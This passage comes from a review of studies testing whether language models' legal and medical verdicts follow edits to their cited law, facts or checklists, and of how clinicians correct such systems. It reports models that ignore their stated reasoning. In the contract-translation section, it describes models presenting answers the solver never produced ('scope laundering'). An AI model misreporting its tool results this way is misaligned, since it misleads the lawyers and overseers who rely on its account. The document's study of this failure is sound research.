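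Llama-3-8B's 21.4% on human rights is probably explained more simply by its low accuracy on the original questions. It answered only 48.1% of them correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the test can show little about how it uses the law.

In the test with precedents, a low percentage is weak evidence that the model ignored the precedent, because changing only a case's name rarely changes which holding fits. The rest of the excerpt and the five options stayed the same, so a good lawyer could often choose the right one without recognising the case. Qwen3-8B kept its answer in all 18 of its usable cases. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant, like the repeated symptoms in the medical exam questions.

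### Noise, small samples and a changed question

Some verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the law. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human rights question without changing its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts changed. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed more verdicts than rewording did in every model they compared, so the choice of article had some effect.

They also replaced the real authority with an invented one. For both Qwen models, this changed more human rights verdicts than Article 3 did (43.3% against 33.3% for the smaller model, and 51.7% against 31.0% for the larger). The comparison is hard to interpret, because a model could reasonably find no violation when the cited article doesn't exist.

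With only 30 cases for each model and task, the figures are imprecise. Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.6% of its human rights verdicts (95% confidence interval 41.4% to 75.9%), and Qwen3-14B changed 31.0% (13.8% to 48.3%). Most differences between models could be due to chance, so the study is a poor basis for choosing one model over another.

A more basic difficulty is that replacing the article changes the legal question. A model asked "Did this violate Article 3?" could answer differently because of the new wording, without applying Article 3 properly. Like the edits to medical exam questions, the swap changes the input, so it can't show whether a verdict would follow a lawyer's correction to the model's existing reasoning.

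Sadhu and colleagues also estimated when each model settled on its verdict. At the end of every sentence, they used the model's internal activations to estimate which verdict it favoured. On the human rights task, no model settled before it had named the article. This is weak evidence that the law came first, because the models nearly always named the article in their opening sentence, before the researchers took their first reading.

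The researchers suggest that the models restate the law as a formality and then decide mostly from the facts. Their evidence is that the models often didn't name the law again after reaching a verdict. But a model can use a law without repeating its name. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model named the area of law again in only 10% of the Supreme Court cases, yet the swap affected its verdicts there more than any other model's.

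### Changing one fact and keeping the law

Other researchers keep the law unchanged and change a fact that should decide the case. The question then stays the same, and they can choose facts for which the right answer is clear.

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,379 problems about law and expense claims and uses a proof checker to establish the answers. Each legal problem comes with its own set of 26 to 32 rules. Half of the rule sets simplify Chinese criminal law and half describe fictional legal systems, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

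Suppose a fictional code bans fishing in a lake, exempts licensed researchers and lets an emergency order cancel the exemption. Taking away a researcher's licence makes her liable for fishing if there is no emergency order. If there is one, she is already liable, so the same edit should not change the verdict.

Wu and colleagues wrote two edited versions of each of 250 cases, 138 of them legal. One version changes a fact that alters the right answer, and the other changes a fact that doesn't. They tested GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax-M3 with and without extended thinking before it answers.

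Models gave the wrong answer after 13% to 24% of the decisive edits to cases they had first answered correctly. Harmless edits changed the answer, or left the model without a valid one, in 23% to 34% of all cases. Models answered both edited versions correctly in 67% to 82% of the cases they had first answered correctly.

MiniMax-M3 missed 24% of the decisive edits without extended thinking and 13% with it. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the model apply the rules to the new facts, although this comparison doesn't show which written steps mattered.

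These models responded to the facts fairly well, but they were given the complete rules. The results also combine legal cases with expense claims. A useful next experiment would change one of the fictional rules, for example by removing the exemption for researchers, while keeping the facts and the question the same. The proof checker could compute the new answer, and the experiment would avoid a complication in the swap between Articles 8 and 3, where the question also changes.

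Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, studied a more worrying failure, in which a model upholds a criminal charge that no longer has a legal basis. They had a language model write a second version of the facts of real Chinese cases, changed so that the charge no longer holds. Pairs of criminal law students checked every case, and a law professor settled their disagreements. This left 11,478 guilty–innocent pairs covering 261 charges.

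Each pair differs in one legally decisive condition, which can be of three kinds:

- An element of the offence is missing. A man who bought stolen goods, for instance, might not have known that they were stolen.
- The act was lawful in the circumstances, as in self-defence.
- The defendant was not responsible, for example because he was too young or because a mental disorder left him unable to control what he did.

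Before any correction, Qwen3-8B upheld the charge in both versions of 624 (54%) of the 1,147 pairs that Wang and colleagues used for development. This share varied widely with the kind of condition. If these pairs have the same mix as the whole dataset, it was roughly 37% for pairs with a missing element, 54% for those where the defendant was not responsible, and about 90% for self-defence and similar justifications. If a lawyer had corrected the record to show that her client acted in self-defence, the verdict would usually have stayed the same.

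In another of their tests, the facts hardly seemed to matter. The model upheld the charge in 97.7% of cases when given the full facts that supported it, and in 93.8% when given only a sentence accusing the defendant of the crime. This was a small base model that gave its verdict without written reasoning, so a modern reasoning model might do much better.

Training on the pairs did not reliably fix the problem. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model judged both versions correctly in 96% of the test pairs where it had previously upheld both charges. But when it received only the accusation, the fine-tuned model upheld every charge. It may have learned to recognise how the innocent versions were written rather than that a charge needs proof.

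PROSE, the method the paper is named after, makes a smaller change to the model's weights and is designed to preserve verdicts that were already right. In 76% of the same pairs, it corrected the verdict on the innocent version and kept the guilty verdict on the other. The share of bare accusations the model upheld fell to 10.3%, but the model upheld only 86.1% of charges with full factual support.

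In the working paper *FACET* (2026), Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula altered the facts of American tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and checked whether models changed the legal factors they gave as reasons for their decisions. According to Sadhu and colleagues' summary, the models did so for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones. Models may list the best-known factors in any tort case regardless of the facts. If so, the factors a lawyer most expects to see in an explanation may reveal the least about how the model reached its decision.

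The tests that change facts measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One fact that should change the answer | Correct new answer in 76–87% of cases first answered correctly |
| Wu and colleagues | One fact that should not change the answer | Changed or missing answer in 23–34% of all cases |
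| Wang and colleagues | One condition that defeats the charge | Charge still upheld in both versions of 54% of pairs |
| *FACET* | Facts behind a tort factor | Stated factors updated for moderately canonical factors only |

A model can reach a verdict that follows the facts without using the law it cites. It might have learned that people who act in self-defence usually go free, and add the relevant article only after reaching its verdict. The fictional rules in *HOLogicBench* make this less likely, because the model can't have learned how courts usually apply them.

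### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose a lawyer is reviewing software that has found a violation in the case of the detainee's letters. The citation in the software's explanation could fail in three ways, and each needs a different check.

The software might cite a judgment that doesn't exist, or a real one that decided something else. The lawyer can discover this by looking up the judgment, without knowing how the software works. But as Sadhu and colleagues point out, a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real law. The lawyer would then need to replace the citation but may be able to keep the verdict.

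The software may cite the correct law even if that law didn't affect its verdict. For example, it may correctly cite Article 8 but would have found a violation of whatever article the question mentioned. A lawyer can't detect this by reading the explanation, because the explanation can be legally perfect. She has to ask about the same facts under a law for which she knows the answer is different, such as Article 3. She should also reword the original question a few times, since rewording alone can change a verdict.

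The verdict may still be right in this situation, and a lawyer who can justify it independently may not care how the software reached it. How it did so matters more if she wants to correct the software, because this is another case of bypass.

Finally, the software may cite the right law but apply it wrongly. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private correspondence when the law permits it and the interference is necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. The software might overlook this exception, or accept the prison's convenience as a sufficient reason. A lawyer can find such mistakes by reading the argument closely.

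Mistakes of this kind seem to be common when rules interact. Wu and colleagues examined 320 model responses, including many wrong ones, using a language model and a human reviewer. In problems about how one rule affects another, 14 of the 19 responses with a confirmed error had misapplied a priority or an exception. Even among correct answers, 12 of 80 rested on faulty reasoning.

A model may also misapply a law because it doesn't know what the law says. In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues gave 17 models 3,123 questions from the Brazilian bar exam and added hints one at a time. The hints covered, in order, the relevant facts and legal issue, the name of the law, its content, how it applied and the conclusion. Smaller models gained little from the early hints, including the law's name, but improved sharply when given the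 law's content and application. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was accurate without hints and remained stable as they were added.

This suggests that software built on a smaller model should retrieve the text of a law instead of relying on the model to reproduce it. Training on legal material may not be enough to make a model state laws accurately. Calais and colleagues examined questions that a model tuned on Brazilian law got wrong and other models got right, and found that misstated laws were by far the most common problem.

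The last hint resembles a lawyer's correction because it gives the model the right conclusion, so the model only has to choose the matching option. The smallest Gemma model's accuracy rose from 45% without hints to 82% with all of them, so it still chose the wrong option 18% of the time when given the whole argument.

If the lawyer corrects the software's reading of the Article 8 exception and the verdict stays the same, her correction may not have been enough to change the result under the law. Alternatively, the software may have misapplied Article 8 in its explanation without using it to reach the verdict. To find out which, she can test a change to the exception that would clearly require the opposite verdict.

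## Making the decision follow the edit

A lawyer whose correction leaves the verdict unchanged can run more tests to find out why, but she would presumably prefer software that responded to it. Somov and colleagues tried three ways of making language models follow an edited checklist: having ordinary code make the final calculation, telling the models more firmly to obey the checklist, and training them to prefer answers that follow it.

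### Handing the last step to code

In the first approach, external execution, the model writes a call to a small program instead of a grade or a verdict. The call sends the checklist as a list of values, such as "True, False, True". The program then applies the decision rule, which in chemistry grading means counting the true items. After an edit, the model passes the test if the values it sends match the edited checklist.

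Somov and colleagues compared eight models on grading, fact-checking and statements about tables. In most cases, the gap between self-consistency and following edits fell below 3 percentage points. On fact-checking, it was at most 3 points for every model. How much the gap shrank on that task is uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap as 63 points in the text and 41 in the table of results. Some small models also struggled to copy the checklist. On grading, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B a gap of 18.

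Using the program often made decisions less accurate when nobody edited the checklist. Average accuracy across the twelve models stayed about the same on grading (28% before, 29% after), but fell from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% on code. Some of the loss must come from unusable calls, since Llama-3.2 3B scored only 9% on fact-checking, which had only two possible verdicts. But a model that fills in a checklist wrongly can also sometimes reach the right verdict by bypassing it, which isn't possible for a program that receives only the checklist.

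External execution is therefore most useful when someone checks the checklist. On these benchmarks, a correct checklist always leads the program to the correct decision. If nobody checks it, most of the fact-checking models would do better without a checklist.

### Firmer instructions and preference training

The strongest instructions told the models to treat the checklist as the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted common sense, and said that only compliance with it would count. The table shows how these instructions and preference training affected Qwen-3 8B. Each figure is the share of cases in which the decision fitted the structure both before and after the edit.

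| Task | Ordinary instructions | Strongest instructions | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Statements about tables | 19% | 19% | 26% |
| Code | 30% | 30% | 37% |

Somov and colleagues conclude from averages for eight of the smaller models that firmer instructions do little. On fact-checking, though, the strongest wording raised the share for three larger models, from 46% to 65% for Qwen-3 14B, from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. These models also became 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate before any edit, perhaps because they now followed their own faulty checklists too. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the share fell from 10% to 1%, but its accuracy dropped to zero, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

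Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. To teach a model to follow edits, the prompt can contain the original task and an edited checklist. For the chemistry student whose checklist went from seven true items to six, the preferred answer would be 6 and the rejected answer 7. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

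$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here p_new is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and p_old is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the original. Suppose the original model gives the answer 7 a probability of 60% and the answer 6 a probability of 30%. If training reverses these probabilities, the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

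Training clearly helped Qwen-3 8B on grading. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%, but it followed edits no better than before, so the gap grew from 41 points to 64. The model probably became better at judging the claims directly, without relying on the checklist. A developer who looked only at accuracy and self-consistency would think the training had worked very well.

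The other model they trained, Llama-3.1 8B, improved by 1 to 3 points on three of the tasks. It gained 12 points on code, but its results there varied widely between training runs.

### Miscounting or bypass

Somov and colleagues give two explanations for why models ignored edits. They conclude that the gap is "largely computational", meaning that the models had trouble applying the decision rule. But they also suggest that on fact-checking, models tend not to revise a verdict they have already chosen, which is a form of bypass.

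The experiment with the program can't show which explanation is right. Suppose two models receive the edited chemistry checklist with six true items, and both answer 7. One miscounted the items, while the other ignored the checklist and graded the student's answer directly. If both now copy the checklist into a call, the program returns 6 for both, because it does the counting for the first model and prevents the second from grading the answer directly.

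A better test would hide the student's answer and ask each model to count the items itself. The first model would probably still make mistakes, but the second would answer 6, because it would have no student's answer to grade.

The explanation may also differ between tasks. On code, bypass seems the more likely explanation for the largest model, because it could usually run the functions without the trace. In chemistry, Qwen-3 1.7B's grades often didn't match even its own unedited checklists, which looks more like trouble with counting.

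A hospital can avoid this question by having its doctors edit a form. The form already contains the values the program needs, so the software can send them directly. Having a language model copy them first would only add a chance of error. Without that step, the decision always follows the edited form if the program is correct. A model is still useful for filling in the form, or for turning a typed comment such as "the operation was six weeks ago" into a proposed change for the doctor to confirm.

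### Calculators that read patient notes

Zhong and colleagues' medical calculators work this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used published descriptions to write a program for each of 55 scores and formulas, then revised it after tests on eight training cases. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's notes and filled in a form for the program. The system got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 69.5% when the researchers trained the same small model to write the final answer itself.

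The small model extracted 97.5% of the individual values correctly, but a form has six values on average, so about 14% of forms would contain at least one mistake if mistakes were independent. The share of all cases with both a wrong value and a wrong answer was lower, about 7%, probably because mistakes cluster in difficult cases and some don't affect the result.

The programs need checking too. When GPT-5.5 wrote them without looking up the rules or repairing its mistakes, they gave the right answer in only 74% of cases, even when every value was correct. Looking up the rules and repairing the programs raised this to 95%.

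Human-written calculators also contain mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the official calculators of MedCalc-Bench, the standard test for this task. (Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version.) In a score that measures a patient's burden of chronic illness, the program never added the points for liver disease because of a misspelling. If a doctor corrected that item from false to true, the total would stay the same. She might suspect bypass, even though the calculation didn't use a language model. A programmer can fix the error for every patient by correcting the spelling.

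Krohn-Grimberghe also tested how much of the difficulty comes from remembering the formulas. Giving one model the rules for each calculator raised its accuracy from 52% to 82%, and most remaining errors involved extraction or arithmetic. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) similarly found that gaps in medical knowledge caused most failures when models worked unaided. Code can supply the formulas and do the arithmetic, which leaves extraction as the main problem.

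Extraction errors can be rare even in real notes. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked 600 scores that a model had extracted from notes about patients' memory and thinking, and found 11 errors. Some errors were scores from a different date, like the old operation in the Wells example. But these scores usually appear in the notes as numbers, while many checklist items require interpretation.

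Notes also omit findings. MedCalc-Bench treats omitted findings as absent or normal, so a doctor reading the form can't tell "no recent surgery" from "nobody recorded whether there was surgery". Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a form with a third option, "unknown". The model must support every value with an exact quotation from the notes, and the software changes the value to "unknown" if it can't find the quotation there. Code then works out every score that is still possible and asks the doctor only about items that could change the decision.

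Suppose a patient's notes record a fast heart rate and an earlier clot, but give no date for her hip operation. If every other Wells item is false, her score is either 3.0 or 4.5, depending on the date. The cut-off is 4, so the software prompts for the date. If she also had a swollen, painful leg, the score would be 6.0 or 7.5, and the software wouldn't need the date because both scores are above the cut-off.

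Vera Zúñiga compared this method with others on 1,200 invented emergency cases, using six calculators and a simulated doctor.

| Method | Right risk category | Risk category too low | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 0.21 |
| Ask about every missing finding | 99.4% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| Ask only when the answer could matter | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
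| Let Claude Opus 5.5 run the whole process | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

Claude was about as accurate as the method that asks only useful questions. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or didn't know, Claude's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for that method. But Claude did slightly better when the notes were messy and the doctor's answers were reliable. The main reason to use code here is therefore that its decisions are predictable and easy to check.

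Real notes would be harder than the invented ones, which were unusually clear and written by a Claude model. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the risk category. For the HEART score, used for chest pain, the figure was 13%. When a report lacks this information, a program that treats missing findings as normal would give a score that looks exact but is based partly on guesses.

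### Turning statutes into code

Tax law is a natural place to try the same design because it consists largely of written rules and arithmetic. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented cases under a simplified part of the US tax code. The models either calculated the tax themselves or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and let the program calculate it.

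| Model | Method | Right to the dollar | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Model calculates | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Program calculates | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Model calculates | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Program calculates | 53 | 13 | 34 |

With a program, both models gave fewer wrong answers, but GPT-5 also gave fewer right ones. Many of its programs failed to run. A failed program can be better than a wrong answer, because the taxpayer then knows to ask an accountant.

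In these tests, the model translated the statutes again for every case. Jurayj and colleagues also gave the models statutes that people had already translated, along with solved examples, and found that this could greatly improve results. This also suits editing better, because experts can check the translated law once, and a lawyer with a new case then only has to check the facts.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a more ambitious system, LexGuard, for Chinese criminal law. With the help of language models, they translated each provision into conditions and a penalty:

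$$\text{ArticleGuard} \wedge \text{ClauseGuard} \Rightarrow \text{Penalty}$$

The article guard checks whether a provision covers this kind of conduct, and the clause guard checks details such as intent, harm and quantity. In a simplified version of the rule on drug dealing, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine carries up to three years in prison if there are no serious circumstances, and selling between 10 and 50 grams carries at least seven years. If a lawyer corrected the quantity from 11 grams to 9, the rule would give a much shorter sentence.

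LexGuard has one language model read a case as a prosecutor would and another read it as a defence lawyer would. Each lists facts and provisions that might apply. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then rejects provisions whose conditions the facts don't meet.

LexGuard was slightly better than GPT-5.2 alone at choosing the provisions that define offences, scoring 79.0 against 75.5 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missing and unnecessary provisions. Both scored lower on general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders, where LexGuard led by 39.1 to 31.1. LexGuard's typical error in predicting sentences was 12.7 months, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5.2. Without the solver, LexGuard's score for offences fell to 61.0, below the 69.9 that GPT-5.2 scored alone in that test.

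Chen and colleagues' worked example shows that the solver can't protect against wrong facts. According to the judgment, police arrested a man who then confessed to selling 2 grams of methamphetamine. He had previously spent time in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. Both language models wrote that he had turned himself in and described this history as earlier convictions. Using these facts, the solver applied a provision that increases the sentence for repeat offenders and another that allows a lighter sentence for surrender. LexGuard's final sentence was two years.

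If a defence lawyer corrected the man's record, the solver would no longer treat him as a repeat offender. But the prison range for the offence would still be up to three years. In this example, a language model chooses the sentence within that range, and its prompt also contains the original case description. LexGuard is therefore rule-bound when it selects the provisions but mixed when it sets the sentence, so the lawyer can't be sure that her correction will shorten the sentence.

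### How faithfully models translate legal text

Contracts are harder to translate into logic than tax rules because they leave so much unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a statement followed from a passage in a nondisclosure agreement, contradicted it or did neither. The models answered directly, translated the text into logic and then decided the answer themselves, or translated it and had the Z3 solver decide.

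| Model | Direct answer | Translation, model decides | Translation, solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

With the solver, only Claude and GPT-OSS scored clearly above the 48% that always choosing the most common answer would have achieved. Part of the problem was code that didn't work. After three repair attempts, 28.7% of Llama's translations were still unusable, though none of Claude's were.

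Every model did better when it decided the answer itself, but its answer then didn't always follow from its translation. The models had instructions to run the solver, yet they often reported an answer that the real solver didn't produce. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it in 15.3% of GPT-OSS's answers and 52.5% of Qwen's (28.6% excluding unusable translations). This is another form of bypass, and formal logic makes it look more convincing. If a lawyer corrected the translation, the model might repeat its answer and present it as the solver's.

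The translations also contained assumptions that weren't in the contract. One passage required only that a party return all materials on request, but the model added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. The solver applies invented rules like any others, so a valid proof can depend on a term that neither party agreed to.

At other times, the solver needs an assumption that nobody has written down. One agreement covered all information, whatever "the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would probably say that this includes information disclosed in conversation, but a solver can't conclude that unless someone adds a rule that speech is a form of disclosure. The people who labelled the examples agreed with each other only 81% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

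Having another language model check the translation may not help much. In one test in *FOL-Proof* (2026), two model judges accepted more than 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 5% and 11% of the incorrect ones. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) likewise found that model judges catch obvious inventions but miss subtle changes.

A lawyer could catch some of these mistakes, but few lawyers can read code written for a solver. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example above, she would see a question such as "Does disclosure in conversation count as a form of disclosure?" She could answer it without reading any logic, and her answer would determine the result. Wang and colleagues have not tested this, but it seems a much better use of her time than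 checking a whole translation.

### Which decisions to give to code

Whatever the form leaves out can't affect the code's decision. Pregnancy raises the risk of blood clots, for example, but the Wells score has no item for it. A language model with the full notes might take a pregnancy into account. If the doctor thinks the pregnancy should change the next test, she has to override the code's recommendation.

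A rule also doesn't remove the need for judgement. On the Wells checklist, one of the two items worth the most points is whether another diagnosis is less likely than embolism. Two good doctors could disagree about that and get totals 3 points apart. The code will follow either answer, so in a borderline case the doctor's answer to this item determines the decision. LexGuard has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues say that it can't yet handle case law or vague legal standards, and that it doesn't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions.

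| Decision | What code can settle | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a drug dose for kidney function | The formula and dose band | Whether the measurements reflect the patient's current condition |
| Choosing the next test for a suspected embolism | The score and cut-off | Whether another diagnosis is less likely |
| Calculating income tax | The amount owed | How to classify unusual payments |
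| Sentencing a drug dealer | The range of sentences | The sentence within that range |
| Deciding a trade-secret dispute | How the issues combine | Whether the security measures were adequate |
| Choosing between surgery and palliative care | Very little | The patient's wishes and how to weigh the risks |

The design suits the first and third decisions best, because most of their inputs are facts someone can look up. It also suits the embolism decision if the software clearly marks the judgement item and leaves it to the doctor. In sentencing, code could calculate the range and show which facts put the case there, and a judge would then choose the sentence. A formula for choosing between surgery and palliative care would respond reliably to every edit, but the programmer would have decided how much the patient's wishes count.

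## What happens when professionals make the corrections

Software that applies every edit is useful only if someone notices which item is wrong. In most experiments so far, researchers already knew the right values and inserted them. A doctor has to find the wrong item herself, often in a hurry and after the software has suggested an answer.

### Finding the wrong step

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who rely on automated advice make two kinds of error. They follow wrong advice, and they miss problems that the software didn't flag. With the Wells checklist, a doctor might accept an operation date that is out of range, or overlook an earlier clot that the software left unticked.

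Explanations should help professionals, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, watched health professionals use a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Fuller explanations increased their trust but also led them to rely too much on the system. Less detailed explanations made them doubt the system and rely too much on themselves. In a later randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

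According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. This favours intermediate structures that are easier to check. A doctor can look up the date of an operation in seconds, but checking whether a mole has an irregular border takes much the same skill as diagnosing it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians who used an AI system that cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the system's answer with extracts from textbooks and guidelines, rated whether each extract supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

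That average includes 23 decisions in which a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. The table covers the cases where either the physician or the system was right, but not both.

| Starting point | What the physician did | No extract seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
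| Physician right, system wrong | Kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Relying on the extracts was sensible on average, because the system was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive extract, compared with 66% of the others. But when an extract seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually abandoned the right answer.

This result rests on only 48 decisions in which the system was wrong and the physician was right. The physicians also rated the extracts after seeing the system's answer, so some may have called an extract supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. They were judging sources rather than reasoning steps, though a list of true findings could mislead a doctor in a similar way if the findings fit the patient but don't establish the diagnosis.

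In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior hormone specialists diagnose 82 difficult cases, then reconsider after reading an AI agent's output. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and all five improved overall. The agent's first choice was wrong in 35 cases, and the published percentages imply that each specialist ended up right in at most three of them. The specialists had probably misdiagnosed some of these cases before seeing the agent's output, because the cases were hard, but they rarely made up for the agent's mistakes.

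Another six doctors saw the agent's output while they were first reading each case. They agreed with it less than the first group did and were right in between 3 and 14 of the cases it got wrong, but they also made more mistakes in cases it got right. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation as a way to reduce over-reliance. The first group did that, yet agreed with the agent more. The doctors in the two groups had different experience, so this comparison is weak evidence against the advice.

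### Clinicians editing concepts

Simulated tests of concept bottleneck models did not show what people would do with the same controls. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave them to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model displayed its own diagnosis and scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". When a clinician moved a concept's slider, the model updated its diagnosis immediately.

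Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 edits, on 32 of the 120 photographs they assessed. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the clinician changed that concept only once for the photograph and set it close to 0 or 1. By this rule, 48 edits were error corrections and 45 were attempts to explore how the model would respond. This classification is a guess at the clinicians' motives, though. A clinician who set a score to 0.7 because they thought a lesion was probably scaly would be counted as exploring.

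The clinicians edited less as the session went on. Furby and colleagues think this was because the clinicians were learning how the model behaved and had less need to experiment, but accept that the novelty may also have worn off.

The twelve participants probably left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected. Each looked at ten photographs with 22 concept scores per photograph, which makes 2,640 scores in total. The model got about 8.8% of concepts wrong on its test data, and at that rate roughly 230 of these scores would be wrong. Even if all 48 error corrections were right, they would have fixed only about a fifth of the wrong scores. The estimate is rough because the model may have done better or worse on these ten photographs, and many of the mistakes may not have mattered for the choice between two diagnoses.

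Editing made little difference to accuracy. Clinicians who edited were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. The concept scores generally became more accurate after edits, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the clinicians gave weight to different concepts, and leakage could produce the same pattern.

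Exploration also makes the model's final accuracy a poor measure of what editing achieved. If a clinician sets "scale" to 1 out of curiosity and doesn't set it back, the model may end with a wrong diagnosis even though she learned something useful from the change.

The effect on trust is just as hard to interpret. On photographs they didn't edit, clinicians agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right about only seven of the ten photographs. On those they edited, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped clinicians trust the model about as much as it deserved, and that those who didn't edit trusted it too much. But clinicians may have edited because they already doubted the diagnosis, which would also explain the lower agreement.

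Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a similar model. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. Of the 52 players who could edit these concepts, 23 did. Some players had a model that often misread the cards because it was trained on aces and sevens in a different style.

| Model | Players who edited | Players who could edit but didn't |
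|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Often misread cards | 84.3% | 75.7% |

The figures are the share of best moves for players who saw the concepts without heat maps. Based on these figures, editing appears worthwhile when the model makes mistakes a person can easily see, but across all the groups the difference between editors and non-editors was not statistically significant. Editors also agreed with the accurate model more often without playing better, which Furby and colleagues read as a sign of too much trust. Players who saw the concepts but could not edit them did play significantly better than players who saw only the suggested move. People may therefore get some of the benefit of an intermediate structure just by reading it.

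### How much clinicians change and how long it takes

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) recorded how four physicians edited rubrics written by a language model. Each rubric listed criteria for grading an AI's answer to a question about a hospital patient. Editing a rubric is similar to editing a diagnostic checklist, since both involve reading each line and changing what is wrong. A missed mistake matters less in a rubric, because it is used to score answers and doesn't produce a decision.

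The physicians made 2,496 judgements about individual criteria. They accepted 89.1% of the criteria as relevant, reworded 1.5% and added new ones amounting to 1.2%. Two orthopaedic surgeons reworded 3.4% of theirs, while two family doctors reworded none. So few changes could mean that the rubrics were good or that the physicians read them quickly. To tell the difference, researchers would have to plant some bad criteria and count how many the physicians caught.

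The physicians rejected criteria about seven times as often as they reworded them. The software required a verdict on every criterion before they could continue, whereas rewording was optional and took more work. Effort seems to matter elsewhere too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A hospital might therefore catch more errors by asking doctors to mark each checklist item right or wrong than by giving them a form with optional edits, at least while the list is short.

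Checking takes time, but there is little evidence on how much. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested software that predicts the risk of death in patients with kidney failure and of premature birth in women expecting more than one baby. The software shows how the risk has changed and which test results influenced the prediction. Users can inspect this information but can't edit it. Each of the 16 participants assessed five cases with the software and five without.

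| Participants with screen recordings | Seconds per case with AI | Seconds per case without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 117.7 | 113.3 |
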